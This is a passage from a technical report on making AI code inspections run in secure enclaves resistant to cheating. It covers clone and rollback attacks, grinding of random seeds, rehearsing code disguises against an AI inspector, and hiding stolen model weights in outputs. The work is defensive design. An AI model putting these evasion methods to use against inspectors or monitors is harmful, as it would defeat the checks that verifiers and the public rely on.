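Neither method prevents a host from letting one copy finish and then starting the next. This gains little in *Proof of Luck*, because each draw requires a wait of about 15 seconds, and by then the round is over. An inspection with a 24-hour deadline leaves time for many more attempts. *Proof of Luck* also allows someone with ten processors ten draws, which is fair in a lottery where everyone may buy processors but not in an inspection. This may be why two studies with overlapping authors seem to disagree about *Proof of Luck*. Briongos and colleagues rate it safe from cloning, while *The Forking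 Way* lists it among the randomised programs that a host can run repeatedly to get a better result.

Both methods also need counters, which, as Briongos and colleagues report, SGX in the cloud no longer offers.

Briongos and Soriente built CloneBuster to let an enclave detect copies of itself without a counter or an outside party. It uses the last-level cache, a fast memory that all of a processor's cores share. Each copy fills the same part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long the data take to read. If another copy has pushed the data out, reading them takes noticeably longer.

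Detection fails if a hostile operating system can steer two copies to different parts of the cache. On the researchers' processor, ten bits of a memory address determine which group of cache slots, called a set, holds the data. The enclave controls six of these bits and the operating system controls the other four. The enclave therefore fixes its six and watches all 2⁴ = 16 sets that the operating system could choose. Each set has 16 slots, so two copies that each fill 12 must collide. The same method can allow a fixed number of copies. If each copy fills six slots, for example, two fit but a third does not.

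In tests, CloneBuster reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no missed copies and no false alarms. With a demanding video encoder running alongside, it scored 0.994 at the recommended setting. CloneBuster slowed a set of cryptographic programs by about 5 per cent on average and added about 800 lines of code.

Those scores apply to short measurements, and an inspection is long. The longest measurement window in the tests has 1,024 readings of about 450 processor cycles each and lasts roughly an eighth of a millisecond, so a 20-minute inspection contains nearly ten million windows. At the false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent that the researchers measured on an otherwise idle machine, an honest run would set off around 19,000 alarms. CloneBuster would therefore have to watch only brief critical steps, such as the moment between raising a counter and sealing a file, or combine many windows before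 raising an alarm. An AI inspector may also disturb the measurements by constantly moving large amounts of data through the cache.

A more basic problem is that CloneBuster, as Briongos and Soriente say, was not designed against a malicious cloud provider. It needs the processor's true specifications, and they expect the provider to report its hardware truthfully to protect its reputation. They consider an attacker who has taken over the operating system of an honest provider's machine, but in an inspection the suspect owns the machine. The prototype also leaves open an attack in which the operating system slows down the thread that CloneBuster uses as a clock. Other software can trigger the alarm by filling the cache, so an alarm doesn't prove that the host made a copy.

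The remaining approach gives each copy a fresh key instead of trying to detect copies. Each enclave generates a new key pair when it starts and never writes the private key to disk, so two copies almost certainly have different keys. *The Forking Way* illustrates this with Twilight, a payment network. A dedicated contract on the blockchain records which key belongs to a payment channel, and the sender encrypts the payment to that key. A dishonest operator can pass the message to a second enclave, but that enclave cannot decrypt it.

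The verifier has to choose the key before the inspection. In the basic nonce exchange, the inspector's public key pk reaches the verifier only with the verdict, so a host can run twenty copies and submit whichever key belongs to a pass. Admission in advance prevents this:

1. The inspector generates its key pair and requests an attestation report with the data field H(j, n, pk), where j names the job and n is the verifier's nonce.
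2. The verifier checks the report, confirms that it has admitted no other key for job j, and records pk.
3. It returns a signed message admitting pk to the job.
4. The inspector checks this message and only then opens the codebase.
5. It signs one verdict and destroys its private key.

The host may start twenty copies and submit any one copy's key, but none of the copies has read the code at that point. The other nineteen never receive an admission, wherever they run. This requires the measured program to contain the verifier's public key, since otherwise the host could write the admission itself. The host must also be unable to duplicate a running enclave along with its key.

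When an admitted inspector crashes, its key is lost, and an honest host needs the verifier to admit another. Fernandez and colleagues describe a similar problem for a server that tries to keep exactly one copy of an application running. If the server admits a replacement whenever the first copy fails to answer, an attacker can delay the first copy's messages and get two copies running. If the server instead waits for an answer, a real crash blocks the application permanently.

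They solve it with leases that typically last a few seconds. A small program inside each enclave checks with the lease service every second and before any operation that could reveal the enclave's state outside it. A copy whose lease has passed to another shuts down. This requires a trusted clock and suits a database that has to be back in service quickly. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) enforces a similar rule when an enclave moves between machines. A registry on the destination machine marks the old copy as finished, so the verifier would need to trust that registry.

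Even if only one copy may run at a time, a host can run twenty copies in turn and obtain twenty verdicts. The verifier of an inspection can tolerate more delay than a lease service can, so it can treat every request for a new key as another attempt at the same job and require the host to account for the previous attempt before admitting a new one.

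## Rollback protection that relies on other machines

Checking a saved file against a counter works only if the host cannot reset the counter. The host owns the machine, and local counters are slow, easy to delete and increasingly hard to find. Several research groups have therefore moved the count to other machines, so a host that restores an old copy of its own disk cannot alone change the record to match. The other machines may store a number, a hash of the latest file, or a full copy of it. A number or a hash is enough to detect an old file, but recovering the latest one requires a full copy.

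### Detection and resistance

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) defines two guarantees. A program with rollback detection always detects when its stored data are out of date and never acts on them, though it may be unable to continue because the newer data may be gone. A program with rollback resistance always recovers from a rollback to a state that it could also have reached after an ordinary crash.

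A system that detects a rollback stops working. That is enough for the verifier, since a host can stop an inspection at any time by cutting the power. Rollback resistance mainly helps an honest host, which would otherwise need the verifier to approve a fresh start after every disk failure.

Neither guarantee covers data that the program never saved, so the inspector should still release nothing until the other machines have confirmed the new count.

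### ROTE: a group of enclaves holds the count

In ROTE, by Matetic and colleagues, every machine in a group runs a helper enclave that looks after the counters of all the other enclaves on that machine. If the inspector has used file 7 and wants to save file 8, the update goes as follows:

1. The inspector asks the helper on its own machine to raise its count.
2. The helper updates its table of counts, raises a counter for the table as a whole, and sends the signed value to the helpers on the other machines.
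3. Each of them stores the value in memory and returns an echo.
4. The first helper waits for enough echoes and sends them back. The others check them and return a final acknowledgement.
5. The first helper seals its table to disk. The inspector then seals its state as file 8 and releases its answer.

After a restart, the helper opens its sealed table and requests the value that each of the other helpers holds for it. It continues only if the table matches the highest value they report. The inspector can then check its own file against the table.

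An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a fast local network, but hundreds of milliseconds or more when the machines were far apart. Both delays are negligible in a 20-minute inspection. A restarted helper also gets back the values it was holding for others, so the host gains nothing by restarting helpers one at a time. According to Matetic and colleagues, the host would have to reset every participating machine to its initial state for a rollback to succeed.

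### Why two quorums must share an intact machine

The inspector cannot wait for every machine to answer, because one may be down. It waits for a fixed number of answers, called a quorum. After a restart, it accepts the highest count reported in a quorum of answers.

Suppose five machines, A to E, hold the count and a quorum is three. The inspector raises the count from 7 to 8. A, B and C store 8, but D and E are slow and still hold 7. The host then returns C to its earlier state, restarts the inspector with file 7, and lets through only the answers from C, D and E. All three report 7, so the inspector accepts the old file.

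With a quorum of four, A, B, C and D would all have stored 8 before the inspector released its answer. Any four machines include at least three of these, so to get four answers of 7, the host would have to reset three of them and block the fourth.

In general, two quorums of size q among n machines share at least 2q − n machines. If the host can reset r machines, the two quorums must share at least r + 1, so that one of the shared machines is intact. If u machines may fail to answer, q can be at most n − u. Together these conditions give

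n ≥ 2u + r + 1

This is ROTE's rule for the size of a group, with r as the number of machines the attacker has compromised. With five machines, the choice of quorum trades one kind of protection for the other:

| Quorum | Machines that any two quorums share | Resets the group can withstand | Missing answers it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | at least 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | at least 3 | 2 | 1 |
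| 5 of 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A host that can reset a machine can usually switch it off too. If it controls f machines, r and u both equal f, and the group needs 3f + 1 members. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2023) shows that no protocol can work with fewer if messages may be delayed indefinitely and a reset machine returns to a valid starting state. Suppose a group consists of A, B and C, and the host controls B. The host lets B communicate only with A until the two agree that run 8 failed. It then resets B and lets it communicate only with C until those two agree that run 8 passed. As long as the host holds up messages between A and C, neither can detect the contradiction.

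The requirement falls to 2f + 1 if each helper draws a new key whenever it starts and keeps it only in memory. The group doesn't recognize a restarted helper's new key, so the helper's answers don't count until the group admits it. The host can still stop helpers from answering, but it can't make them report an old value. If too many restart at once, the group stops. Decentralized Thoughts warns that this depends on everyone agreeing which keys are current, and a host that starts two groups at set-up could give each verifier a different list.

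### Lightweight Collective Memory: the clients hold the evidence

Brandenburger and colleagues do without helper enclaves. In their protocol, Lightweight Collective Memory, the clients who use an enclave keep a short record of its history. In an inspection, the clients would be the verifiers. The enclave numbers each request and adds it to a hash chain, in which every value depends on all the earlier ones:

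new hash = H(old hash, request, request number, client)

Each client keeps the number and hash from the last answer it received and sends them with its next request. The enclave compares them with its own record of what it last sent that client, and halts if they differ. If a regulator has received the answer to request 8 and the host restores the state from request 7, the regulator's next request will expose the rollback.

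A fork takes longer to expose. Suppose the host starts two copies from the same state and connects regulator A to one and regulator B to the other. Each regulator sees a consistent history, but the two chains differ, so the host must keep each regulator on its own copy permanently to avoid a mismatch. The regulators can still uncover the fork by comparing hashes over the phone.

Every answer also includes the number of the latest request that a majority of clients is known to have seen. If the host has split off a minority of clients, this number stops rising for that minority. A cautious regulator could wait until a majority is known to have seen its request before relying on the verdict.

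A key-value store in an SGX enclave still kept 72 to 98 per cent of its throughput when the researchers added the protocol. But a regulator that inspects once a year may not discover a rollback for a year, and a new regulator has no history to compare. The protocol also assumes that the clients trust one another. They all share one encryption key, so a dishonest client could pose as another, and rival governments would at least need separate keys.

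### Nimble: a ledger with its own interface

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes a cloud service that keeps append-only ledgers, which are lists that a program can add entries to but nobody can remove entries from. Ordinary cloud storage holds the full ledgers and needs no special trust. Small programs called endorsers run in enclaves on several machines and keep only the last entry of each ledger in memory.

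A program has to use three commands: one opens a ledger, one appends an entry, and one reads the latest entry. An inspector would save its state like this:

1. It signs the new state together with the ledger's label and the next entry number, 8.
2. It asks Nimble to append this as entry 8.
3. The cloud storage adds the entry. Each endorser checks that its own last entry is number 7, replaces it with the new one, and signs the result.
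4. Once a majority of endorsers have signed, the inspector gets their signatures as a receipt and releases its answer.

After a restart, the inspector asks for the latest entry and includes a nonce. A majority of endorsers must sign the entry and the nonce together, so the host can't answer with an old receipt. A bare majority is enough because endorsers use the fresh-key method. An endorser has no command for returning to an earlier state, and it loses its key if it restarts.

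With three endorsers in separate Azure data-centre zones and a fast in-memory store, the median request took less than 2.5 milliseconds. With Azure's replicated table storage, an append typically took 30 to 40 milliseconds and occasionally up to 2 seconds. Programming is the larger burden. Angel and colleagues spent three person-months and wrote 1,689 lines of code to adapt the Hadoop file system, which large data-processing jobs use. An inspector's wrapper that saves only a run number, a hash and a verdict would take far less work.

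Unlike ROTE, Nimble also lets an operator replace endorsers. The old ones sign their final state and erase their keys, and the new ones check that state before they start. The replacement took about 7 seconds with a million ledgers. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) uses a group of enclaves to protect records such as how much of a privacy budget an analysis has used. It calls such replacement critical for production systems.

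If a majority of endorsers lose their memory at once, Nimble can issue no more receipts. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers keep snapshots and explicitly ask for a new instance that starts from a snapshot. In an inspection, only the verifier should be able to make that request, as after a counter lockout.

### Rollbaccine: copies of every disk write

Chu and colleagues designed Rollbaccine to protect programs without rewriting them. It sits below the file system and intercepts everything a program writes to disk. It encrypts each block, keeps a hash of it in protected memory, and sends a copy to one or more backup machines that also run in enclaves. When a program requires a write to survive a crash, Rollbaccine waits for the backups to confirm. It copies all other writes in the background, since an ordinary disk may lose those in a crash anyway.

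A machine that restarts receives a new identity and joins a new configuration, which shuts out any copy still running under the old one. It fetches the hashes from the most up-to-date machine, checks its whole disk against them, and replaces any stale blocks. In a test with a 600-gigabyte disk, fetching the hashes took 11 seconds and checking the disk took about six and a half minutes.

Rollbaccine recovers from up to f attacked or failed machines, where the operator chooses f. If the host attacks all the machines at once, Rollbaccine still detects the rollback but can't recover.

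A PostgreSQL database's throughput fell by 15 per cent and its latency rose by 19 per cent. The Hadoop file system and a simulated web server slowed down less. But a simulated mail server, which forces a write to disk every few operations, lost 71 per cent of its throughput, and its latency rose to 2.7 times the original.

Chu and colleagues also report that Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble on file-system operations that write data. To match Rollbaccine's protection in that test, they made Nimble protect every operation separately, which limited the Nimble version to fewer than a hundred operations per second. Nimble's designers had grouped a hundred operations under each ledger entry, which let a host undo tens of milliseconds of work. The lower rate is a serious handicap for a file system, but it doesn't matter for an inspector that saves its state a few times an hour.

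*CRISP* lets developers make the same trade-off between speed and protection. It ties disk writes to a monotonic counter, which ROTE or Lightweight Collective Memory can provide, and one increment can cover several writes. Until that increment is complete, the host can roll back all of those writes. A program can make a call that waits for the counter to catch up, and an inspector should do this before releasing a verdict.

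Some of these methods are already in commercial use. CCF, Microsoft's ledger for Azure, runs a complete replication protocol inside enclaves, and Rollbaccine relies on CCF to issue new identities. Signal's key-recovery service, SVR3, protects its stored state with a modified version of Raft, a standard protocol for keeping copies consistent.

### TEE-Rex: helpers that restart at the wrong moment

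Keshavarzi and colleagues show how a helper that restarts during an update can defeat a majority, even when no machine deliberately returns an old value. Suppose helpers X, Y and Z all hold a count of 7, and the inspector raises it to 8.

1. Z stores 8 and confirms.
2. Z restarts with empty memory and asks X and Y for the current value. The new one has not reached them yet, so Z goes back to 7.
3. Y receives 8 and confirms. The inspector now has two confirmations out of three and releases its answer.
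4. The host restarts the inspector with file 7 and blocks Y. X and Z both report 7.

ROTE avoids this error by checking with the same helpers a second time. But Keshavarzi and colleagues point out that those helpers may not all be available both times, so ROTE can get stuck.

Their own algorithm, TEE-Rex, numbers the restarts. Each confirmation includes the helper's restart number and the highest restart numbers it has recorded for the other helpers. In the example, Y records that Z has restarted when Z requests the current value. Y's later confirmation includes this, so the inspector discards Z's first confirmation and repeats its request. A helper's restart number must survive a restart, so the helper stores each new number on the other helpers before using it. No machine needs a trusted counter or a reliable disk.

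When nothing crashes, a read or write in TEE-Rex takes four message delays, or two round trips, which is the theoretical minimum. TEE-Rex needs at least d + c + 1 helpers, where d is the number that may never come back and c is the number that may restart at least once. It also tolerates any number of restarts if they are far enough apart. If these conditions fail, TEE-Rex may stop, but it won't return an old value. The proofs cover the algorithm, so they don't rule out mistakes in a program that implements it.

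The paper also found a fault in earlier work. Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, in *RR*, had proposed in 2023 that a restarted machine should mark its answers as suspicious until it has checked its state with others. Let F be the number of machines that may be unreachable, M the number that the host may roll back, and s the number of suspicious answers. Their quorums are

machines needed = max(M, F) + F + 1

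answers needed to write = max(M, F) + 1

answers needed to read = F + min(s, M) + 1

Reads need fewer answers when no machine has restarted recently. With F = 3 and M = 4, the group needs eight machines. A write needs five answers, and a read needs four, or up to eight after restarts. However, the quorum sizes alone do not make a protocol safe. Keshavarzi and colleagues showed that the storage protocol built on this model can return an old value, because it counts confirmations from machines that restart during a write.

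### Who runs the other machines

Most of these designs come from cloud computing. Chu and colleagues accept that a malicious provider could attack every copy at once, but expect the threat of customer action to deter it. In an inspection, the host is the suspect. If it runs all the helpers, it can reset ROTE's whole group to its initial state, or it can wipe Nimble's endorsers, blame a power failure and ask for a new ledger.

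If the verifier runs all the helper machines, the host can't erase anything, but it depends on a rival to keep the inspections going. A hostile verifier could switch the helpers off and accuse the host of missing its deadline.

One compromise is to divide the machines among several administrators. Dinis and colleagues recommend setting M to at least the largest number of machines under any one administrator. In their example, three companies run ten machines in four data centres, and the company with the most machines runs four, so M is 4. This assumes that the companies do not collude.

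If the host and verifier are rivals, the smallest useful group would be three helpers, one each for the host, the verifier and a neutral party. With fresh keys, any two are enough, and no party acting alone can erase the count or stop the inspections. But the host keeps its helper in its own building, so that helper must resist tampering by the host. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. If the host extracts its helper's key, it can make that helper report an old value. Then r and u are both 1, and the group needs four independent parties with a quorum of three. The fourth would be a second neutral party that both sides trust, and finding one may be harder than building the software.

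A single verifier that is online during inspections can keep its own record of the jobs it has accepted, with the latest count and a hash of the inspector's latest file. When the inspector starts, it sends a nonce, and the verifier returns the count and hash, signed together with the nonce. Before the inspector releases a verdict, it sends the new hash and waits for a signed confirmation. This adds perhaps a second to a 20-minute inspection. The verifier needs ordinary backups but no quorum, because it trusts its own records. The host should keep the signed messages as proof in case the verifier later misstates the count.

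The distributed designs become useful when there are several verifiers. Suppose ten countries each inspect the same developer under an agreement that allows one minor breach in total. If each country keeps a separate record, the developer can use that allowance ten times. One country could keep the record for all of them, but the other nine might suspect it of deleting an ally's failures. A shared group of helpers also suits verifiers that are offline for long periods, or a host that refuses to connect its inspection machines to a foreign government.

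All these designs protect only what the inspector has written to a particular record. As with unregistered counters, a host could open twenty Nimble ledgers, run the inspector once with each, and show the verifier only the one that contains a pass. The endorsers would preserve every fail on the other nineteen, but the host would not have to tell the verifier that those ledgers exist.

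## Verifier-issued challenges and randomness the host cannot choose

The host with twenty ledgers benefits from them only because the inspector's verdict can differ between runs. If every run of a job gave the same verdict, extra ledgers, copies and machines would not help the host. Using a seed that the host knows in advance is not enough, because the host can edit its code until some version passes. The host therefore has to commit to its code before someone else supplies the randomness.

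### Commit, challenge, run

In the running example, the inspection goes as follows:

1. The verifier opens job j, the June inspection of the serving code.
2. The host sends x, the hash of its codebase, as a commitment. The verifier records x and accepts no other value for job j.
3. The verifier draws a 256-bit random challenge c and sends it to the host.
4. The inspector receives j and c, reads the codebase and computes x itself.
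5. It derives its seed:

   seed = H(x, c, j)

6. It takes all its random choices from this seed, reaches verdict v, and requests an attestation report with the data field H(j, c, x, v, pk).
7. The verifier checks the certificate and confirms that x and c match its records.

The challenge also serves as the nonce that shows the certificate is fresh.

The verdict now depends only on the codebase, the challenge and the job. The host can restart the inspector, feed it an old file or run copies on ten machines, and every run will return the same v. A violator with a 5 per cent chance of passing still has a 5 per cent chance after 720 runs, so a pass keeps its likelihood ratio of 19. This protection doesn't require the inspector to keep a counter or the verifier to limit the number of copies. An honest host whose machine crashes can run the inspector again, so the verifier can allow a generous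 deadline.

The challenge in the formula keeps the seed secret until the host has committed. The hash x ties the seed to the files that the inspector actually reads, so a host that loads different code gets an unrelated seed and a certificate that the verifier rejects. The job identifier j matters if the verifier uses one public random value for many inspections, because without it, code that passed one inspection by luck would pass them all.

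### Grinding: what goes wrong if the challenge comes first

If the verifier sends c before the host commits, the host can search in private for a version of its code that passes, as it can with a deterministic inspector, because every edit to the code changes x and produces a new seed. Cryptographers call this grinding. After about twenty attempts, the host commits to the version that passed and makes a single attested run.

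Using H(x, j) as the seed, with no challenge, has the same flaw, though it is tempting because the host and the verifier need not exchange messages during the inspection. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how little effort grinding can take in such a case. Their system lets a provider prove that it ran a language model correctly. Proving the whole computation takes too long, so the provider divides it into chunks, commits to the values that pass between them, and proves only a sample. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it proves the two chunks that touch the input and the output, plus three of the other 161. A single false chunk among those 161 has a 1.9 per cent chance of being in the sample.

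If a hash of the provider's own commitments determines the sample, the provider can keep trying false values until one produces a sample that misses the affected chunks. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and one false value affected two of 25 chunks. Even if the sample covered 20 of the 25, the provider would need only about 30 attempts on average, or less than half a second. With an inspection that takes 20 minutes, each attempt is roughly 100,000 times slower, but a host with twenty machines could still make twenty attempts in that time.

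Lim and Yong therefore require an outside service to record exactly one set of commitments for each request before any challenge exists. The auditor then sends a fresh random value, or both sides use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. They must agree in advance on which of the beacon's numbers to use. The provider regains its advantage if it can register many commitments and choose among them later, or retry under a new request name. (They specify this service but did not build it.)

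The same applies to job identifiers. If the developer can open twenty jobs for twenty versions of its serving code, it gets twenty seeds. The identifier should therefore name the obligation, such as the June inspection, rather than the code version. If the code fails and the developer corrects it, the verifier can open a follow-up job that refers to the failed one.

### A check that the host knows in advance

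Fixed, public seeds are convenient because anyone can repeat the check later. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, tested the drawback of such seeds in records of hardware benchmarks. Suppose a record lists C as a chip's result for multiplying the matrices A and B. Repeating the multiplication would be slow, so the checker draws a random vector r, called the probe, and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work, and the two results usually differ if C is wrong.

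If the reported product contains an error E, then C = AB + E, and

Cr = ABr + Er

The check therefore detects the error E only if Er is nonzero. Someone who knows r in advance can choose an error for which Er = 0. For example, if r is (1, −1), they can add the same amount to both entries in a row, and the two additions cancel in Er.

Alpay and Başaran constructed an error with half the norm of the product, and the check accepted the result. They then put the same error on four machines that normally produce bit-identical results. The check accepted all four results, and comparing them did not reveal the error because they still matched. When they derived the probe from a hash of the reported output, the check rejected all four.

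An inspector with a published seed is vulnerable in the same way, and repeating the inspection on four trustworthy machines would produce the same false pass each time.

When the probe is derived from the output, the person reporting the output can keep changing it in search of a probe that misses the error (grinding). Deriving the probe this way still works for matrices because each extra probe takes little compute and at least halves the chance of missing an error, so a hundred probes would make that search infeasible. But the search is easy against an AI inspector that passes one violator in 20, so the inspector's challenge has to come from a source the reporter doesn't control.

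### What the host leaves out

A commitment prevents the host from changing its material later, but it does not show that the material was complete. If the developer deletes the file with the bypass before computing x, no challenge will reveal it to the inspector.

*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) identifies this gap in its own design for supervising banks. The bank has to show an examiner that its lending model approves white and nonwhite applicants at similar rates, using zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that a statement is true. The examiner issues a nonce, and a fixed rule uses it to select rows from the bank's records. The bank can't influence the selection after it sees the nonce. However, it never commits to the full set of records, so it could remove unfavourable ones beforehand and the proof would still verify.

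The bank can defeat the sampling by removing the records that reveal a violation. If there are ten such records among 1,000, a random sample of 100 has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. Once the bank has removed all ten, the chance is zero.

Uddin and colleagues propose that the bank commit to its full records when it submits the reports that regulators already require, before the examiner issues a nonce. To remove records, the bank would then also have to falsify a dated official report. They have not implemented this step. Their experiment on 32,768 rows of real mortgage data used a fixed, published nonce and did not include a commitment to the pool from which the rows came. They only sketch a security argument for the complete design, and it assumes that the bank cannot predict the random value or alter its records after committing.

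For serving code, the software the developer actually runs can take the place of the official report. The verifier could check that the developer's servers run the program that Imamura's second enclave compiled from the committed files. A developer that left the bypass out of its commitment would then have to leave it out of its product too.

### Rehearsal on a private copy

A challenge does not stop the developer from rehearsing on its own copy of the inspector before it commits. With random seeds of its own, it can estimate how often each version of its code passes and commit to the best one. The challenge changes the violator's chance of success as follows:

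- If the host knows the seed in advance: the chance that at least one version passes under that seed
- If the verifier issues the challenge after the commitment: the pass rate of the best version the host has found

The first probability is close to 1 if the host can try enough versions. The second may be much lower, but it can still be far above the average false-pass rate.

Suppose most ways of disguising the bypass pass 5 per cent of the time, but one in a hundred passes 60 per cent of the time. The developer writes 100 versions and runs the inspector ten times on each. A typical version passes once or not at all, so the good disguise stands out by passing about six times. At 20 minutes a run, the search takes two weeks on one machine or a little over eight hours on 40. The developer then has a 60 per cent chance of passing the real inspection, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of only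 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. A rate of 60 per cent is plausible, since Sheshadri and colleagues' agent missed one of the planted behaviours in 73 per cent of runs.

The inspector can run several times on one challenge by adding a run number i to the formula:

seedᵢ = H(x, c, j, i)

The host still can't select among the results, because the rule for combining them is part of the agreed program. The next table compares some rules, assuming that the runs are independent and that compliant code passes 95 per cent of them.

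| Passes required | Compliant hosts that pass | Violators with an ordinary version (5%) | Violators with a rehearsed version (60%) | Likelihood ratio against a rehearsed violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95% | 5% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 68% | 1.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 0.003% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | under 0.0001% | 8% | 10 |

Majority voting works very well against an ordinary violator but slightly helps one that has rehearsed, because the version it chose passes a single inspection more than half the time. Requiring five passes out of five works much better against rehearsal, but it fails nearly a quarter of compliant hosts. Those hosts can also rehearse and, before they commit, rewrite any code that the inspector tends to misread.

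The verifier could instead keep the inspector's instructions secret and send them encrypted to the enclave only after the host has committed. That would make rehearsal less accurate, but the host could not check beforehand that the instructions won't extract its secrets. As a compromise, the parties could agree on a public set of a thousand instructions and use the challenge to select among them. The host could rehearse with all of them, but it would need a disguise that works against most of them.

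Whatever the rule, the verifier should estimate the false-pass rate using a team that has had time to practise deceiving the inspector, because a rate measured on ordinary violations will be too low.

### When a rerun is not an exact repeat

If the inspector's arithmetic varies between runs, the same seed can lead to different verdicts, and the host can again rerun the job and pick the verdict it prefers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different texts.

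*DiFR* presents a way to check a model's output despite such variation. A customer wants to know whether a provider really ran the promised model, and the two share a random seed. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores:

chosen token = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is noise computed from the seed. The verifier feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model, adds the same noise, and measures how far each of the provider's tokens scores below the verifier's top choice. Rounding produces occasional small gaps, while a different model or seed produces more and larger ones.

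More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the promised model from a cheaper version with weights compressed to four bits. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method also withstood a provider that adjusted its temperature to deceive a simpler statistical test. It did less well when the provider and verifier used different chips. With different chips, its standard score could no longer reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for one of the three models.

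Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the larger one to check. Their method also needs the model's weights and input. In an inspection, the verifier has the inspector's weights but not the code the inspector read, so it would have to repeat the run in another enclave.

A 98 per cent match between tokens also does not mean that 98 per cent of verdicts would repeat, because the verifier compares each token given the provider's text up to that point. In a real rerun, the first different token becomes part of the text and can change everything that follows. If each token had an independent 2 per cent chance of differing, only 13 per cent of reruns would produce 100 tokens without diverging.

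The host's remaining freedom matters more in an inspection than in some other uses, because a host that wants to pass only needs to change one word. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of check to a different problem, a hacked server that hides a model's weights in its answers. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the check slowed the theft by a factor of at least 200, which could turn a day into more than six months.

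An inspector should therefore get exactly the same result each time it repeats a run. Karvonen and colleagues note that this is largely possible on fixed hardware, with software that adds numbers in the same order however many requests the machine is handling. The measured code should not start on any other set-up. If the host could choose among four set-ups that gave independent verdicts, a violator's chance of passing would rise from 5 to 19 per cent. The inspector should also set its time limit in tokens, because the host can slow the machine down, and check every file the host supplies against x.

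### Committing to everything and choosing later

A developer that passes the code inspection might still misuse its models on other machines. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends commitment and challenge to all the AI work in a data centre:

1. Simple devices called network taps hash all the traffic that enters and leaves each group of AI servers. Host and verifier both receive the hashes, and the host keeps the traffic.
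2. Later, the verifier picks a random subset of the hashes and sends it to isolated computers on the host's premises.
3. The host gives these computers the traffic behind the chosen hashes. If any is missing or does not match, the host has failed the challenge.
4. At least three computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party, repeat the AI computations and check them against the rules. AI inspectors may help with this.
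5. The computers compare their results and release a short verdict to both sides only if they agree.

The host cannot filter the records in advance, because the taps hash everything that passes. It cannot discard a bad verdict either, since both sides receive it at the same time. The design depends on physical security rather than on a chip that both sides trust. Guards and sensors must keep data from bypassing the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. The taps also provide no information about a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists.

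To repeat a computation exactly, the isolated computers must be given the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests each chip processed at once. Only the last of these changes during normal operation, and Cankaya points out that the host can log it as a single number.

The formula for repeated runs applies here too. If a share f of the records shows a violation that the inspection always recognises, n random samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 300 samples, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation that affects 1 per cent of the records. With 3,000, it has the same chance of catching one that affects 0.1 per cent. The number of samples needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so the method is practical for very large data centres. But it is poor at finding rare violations.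 If a developer uses its bypass for ten of ten million requests, 3,000 samples have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one of them.

The host must not be able to predict what the verifier will check. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly assume this, because an attacker could otherwise hide stolen data in the unchecked answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar risk when customers test a provider only at temperature zero. The provider could run the proper model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

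Cankaya expects attackers to rehearse in secret on replicas of the system and to use only the methods that prove reliable. But the verifier can re-examine old records with new inspection software, which the host could not have rehearsed against because it did not yet exist. Cankaya also assumes that a cheating state wants to remain undetected. Such a state will not cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. A violator with a 60 per cent chance of passing has a 40 per cent chance of exposure, so the loss would have to be more than 2.5 times the gain to deter it. Honest mistakes weaken this deterrent because a state can blame a failed check on a malfunction.

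The proposal is an early draft design, and experts are invited to point out its faults. Some parts do not exist yet, including a hard-wired filter to remove hidden signals from network traffic.

### Could the verifier abuse the challenge?

A verifier that has never seen the code cannot tell which challenge will produce a fail. But a government that has stolen the code could try challenges on its own copy of the inspector until one does. If compliant code fails 5 per cent of the time, this takes about twenty attempts. A regulator that wants to protect a company could search for a pass in the same way if the company shared its code. And if the challenge determines which records the host must disclose, the verifier could choose one that exposes trade secrets.

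Uddin and colleagues consider a supervisor that favours a bank. They propose computing the nonce from a public beacon's output, which the supervisor does not control, and having the examiner sign it. But a supervisor that can choose the date could wait until the beacon produces a convenient number, so Uddin and colleagues want supervisors to publish the dates for all banks in advance, for example at the start of each quarter. Karamuk and colleagues likewise use a future round of a beacon that several parties run together.

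Two parties can also produce the randomness themselves, without a beacon:

1. The verifier draws a random number a and sends the host its hash, H(a).
2. The host draws a random number b and sends it to the verifier together with x.
3. The verifier reveals a, and the host checks it against the hash.
4. The inspector derives its seed:

   seed = H(x, a, b, j)

The verifier fixed a before it knew x or b, and the host fixed x and b before it knew a, so neither can try different values until it gets a challenge it prefers. Neither can predict the seed as long as each keeps its own number secret until the step where it sends that number. If the verifier refuses to reveal a, the host can prove that it was waiting, provided the verifier signed its first message.

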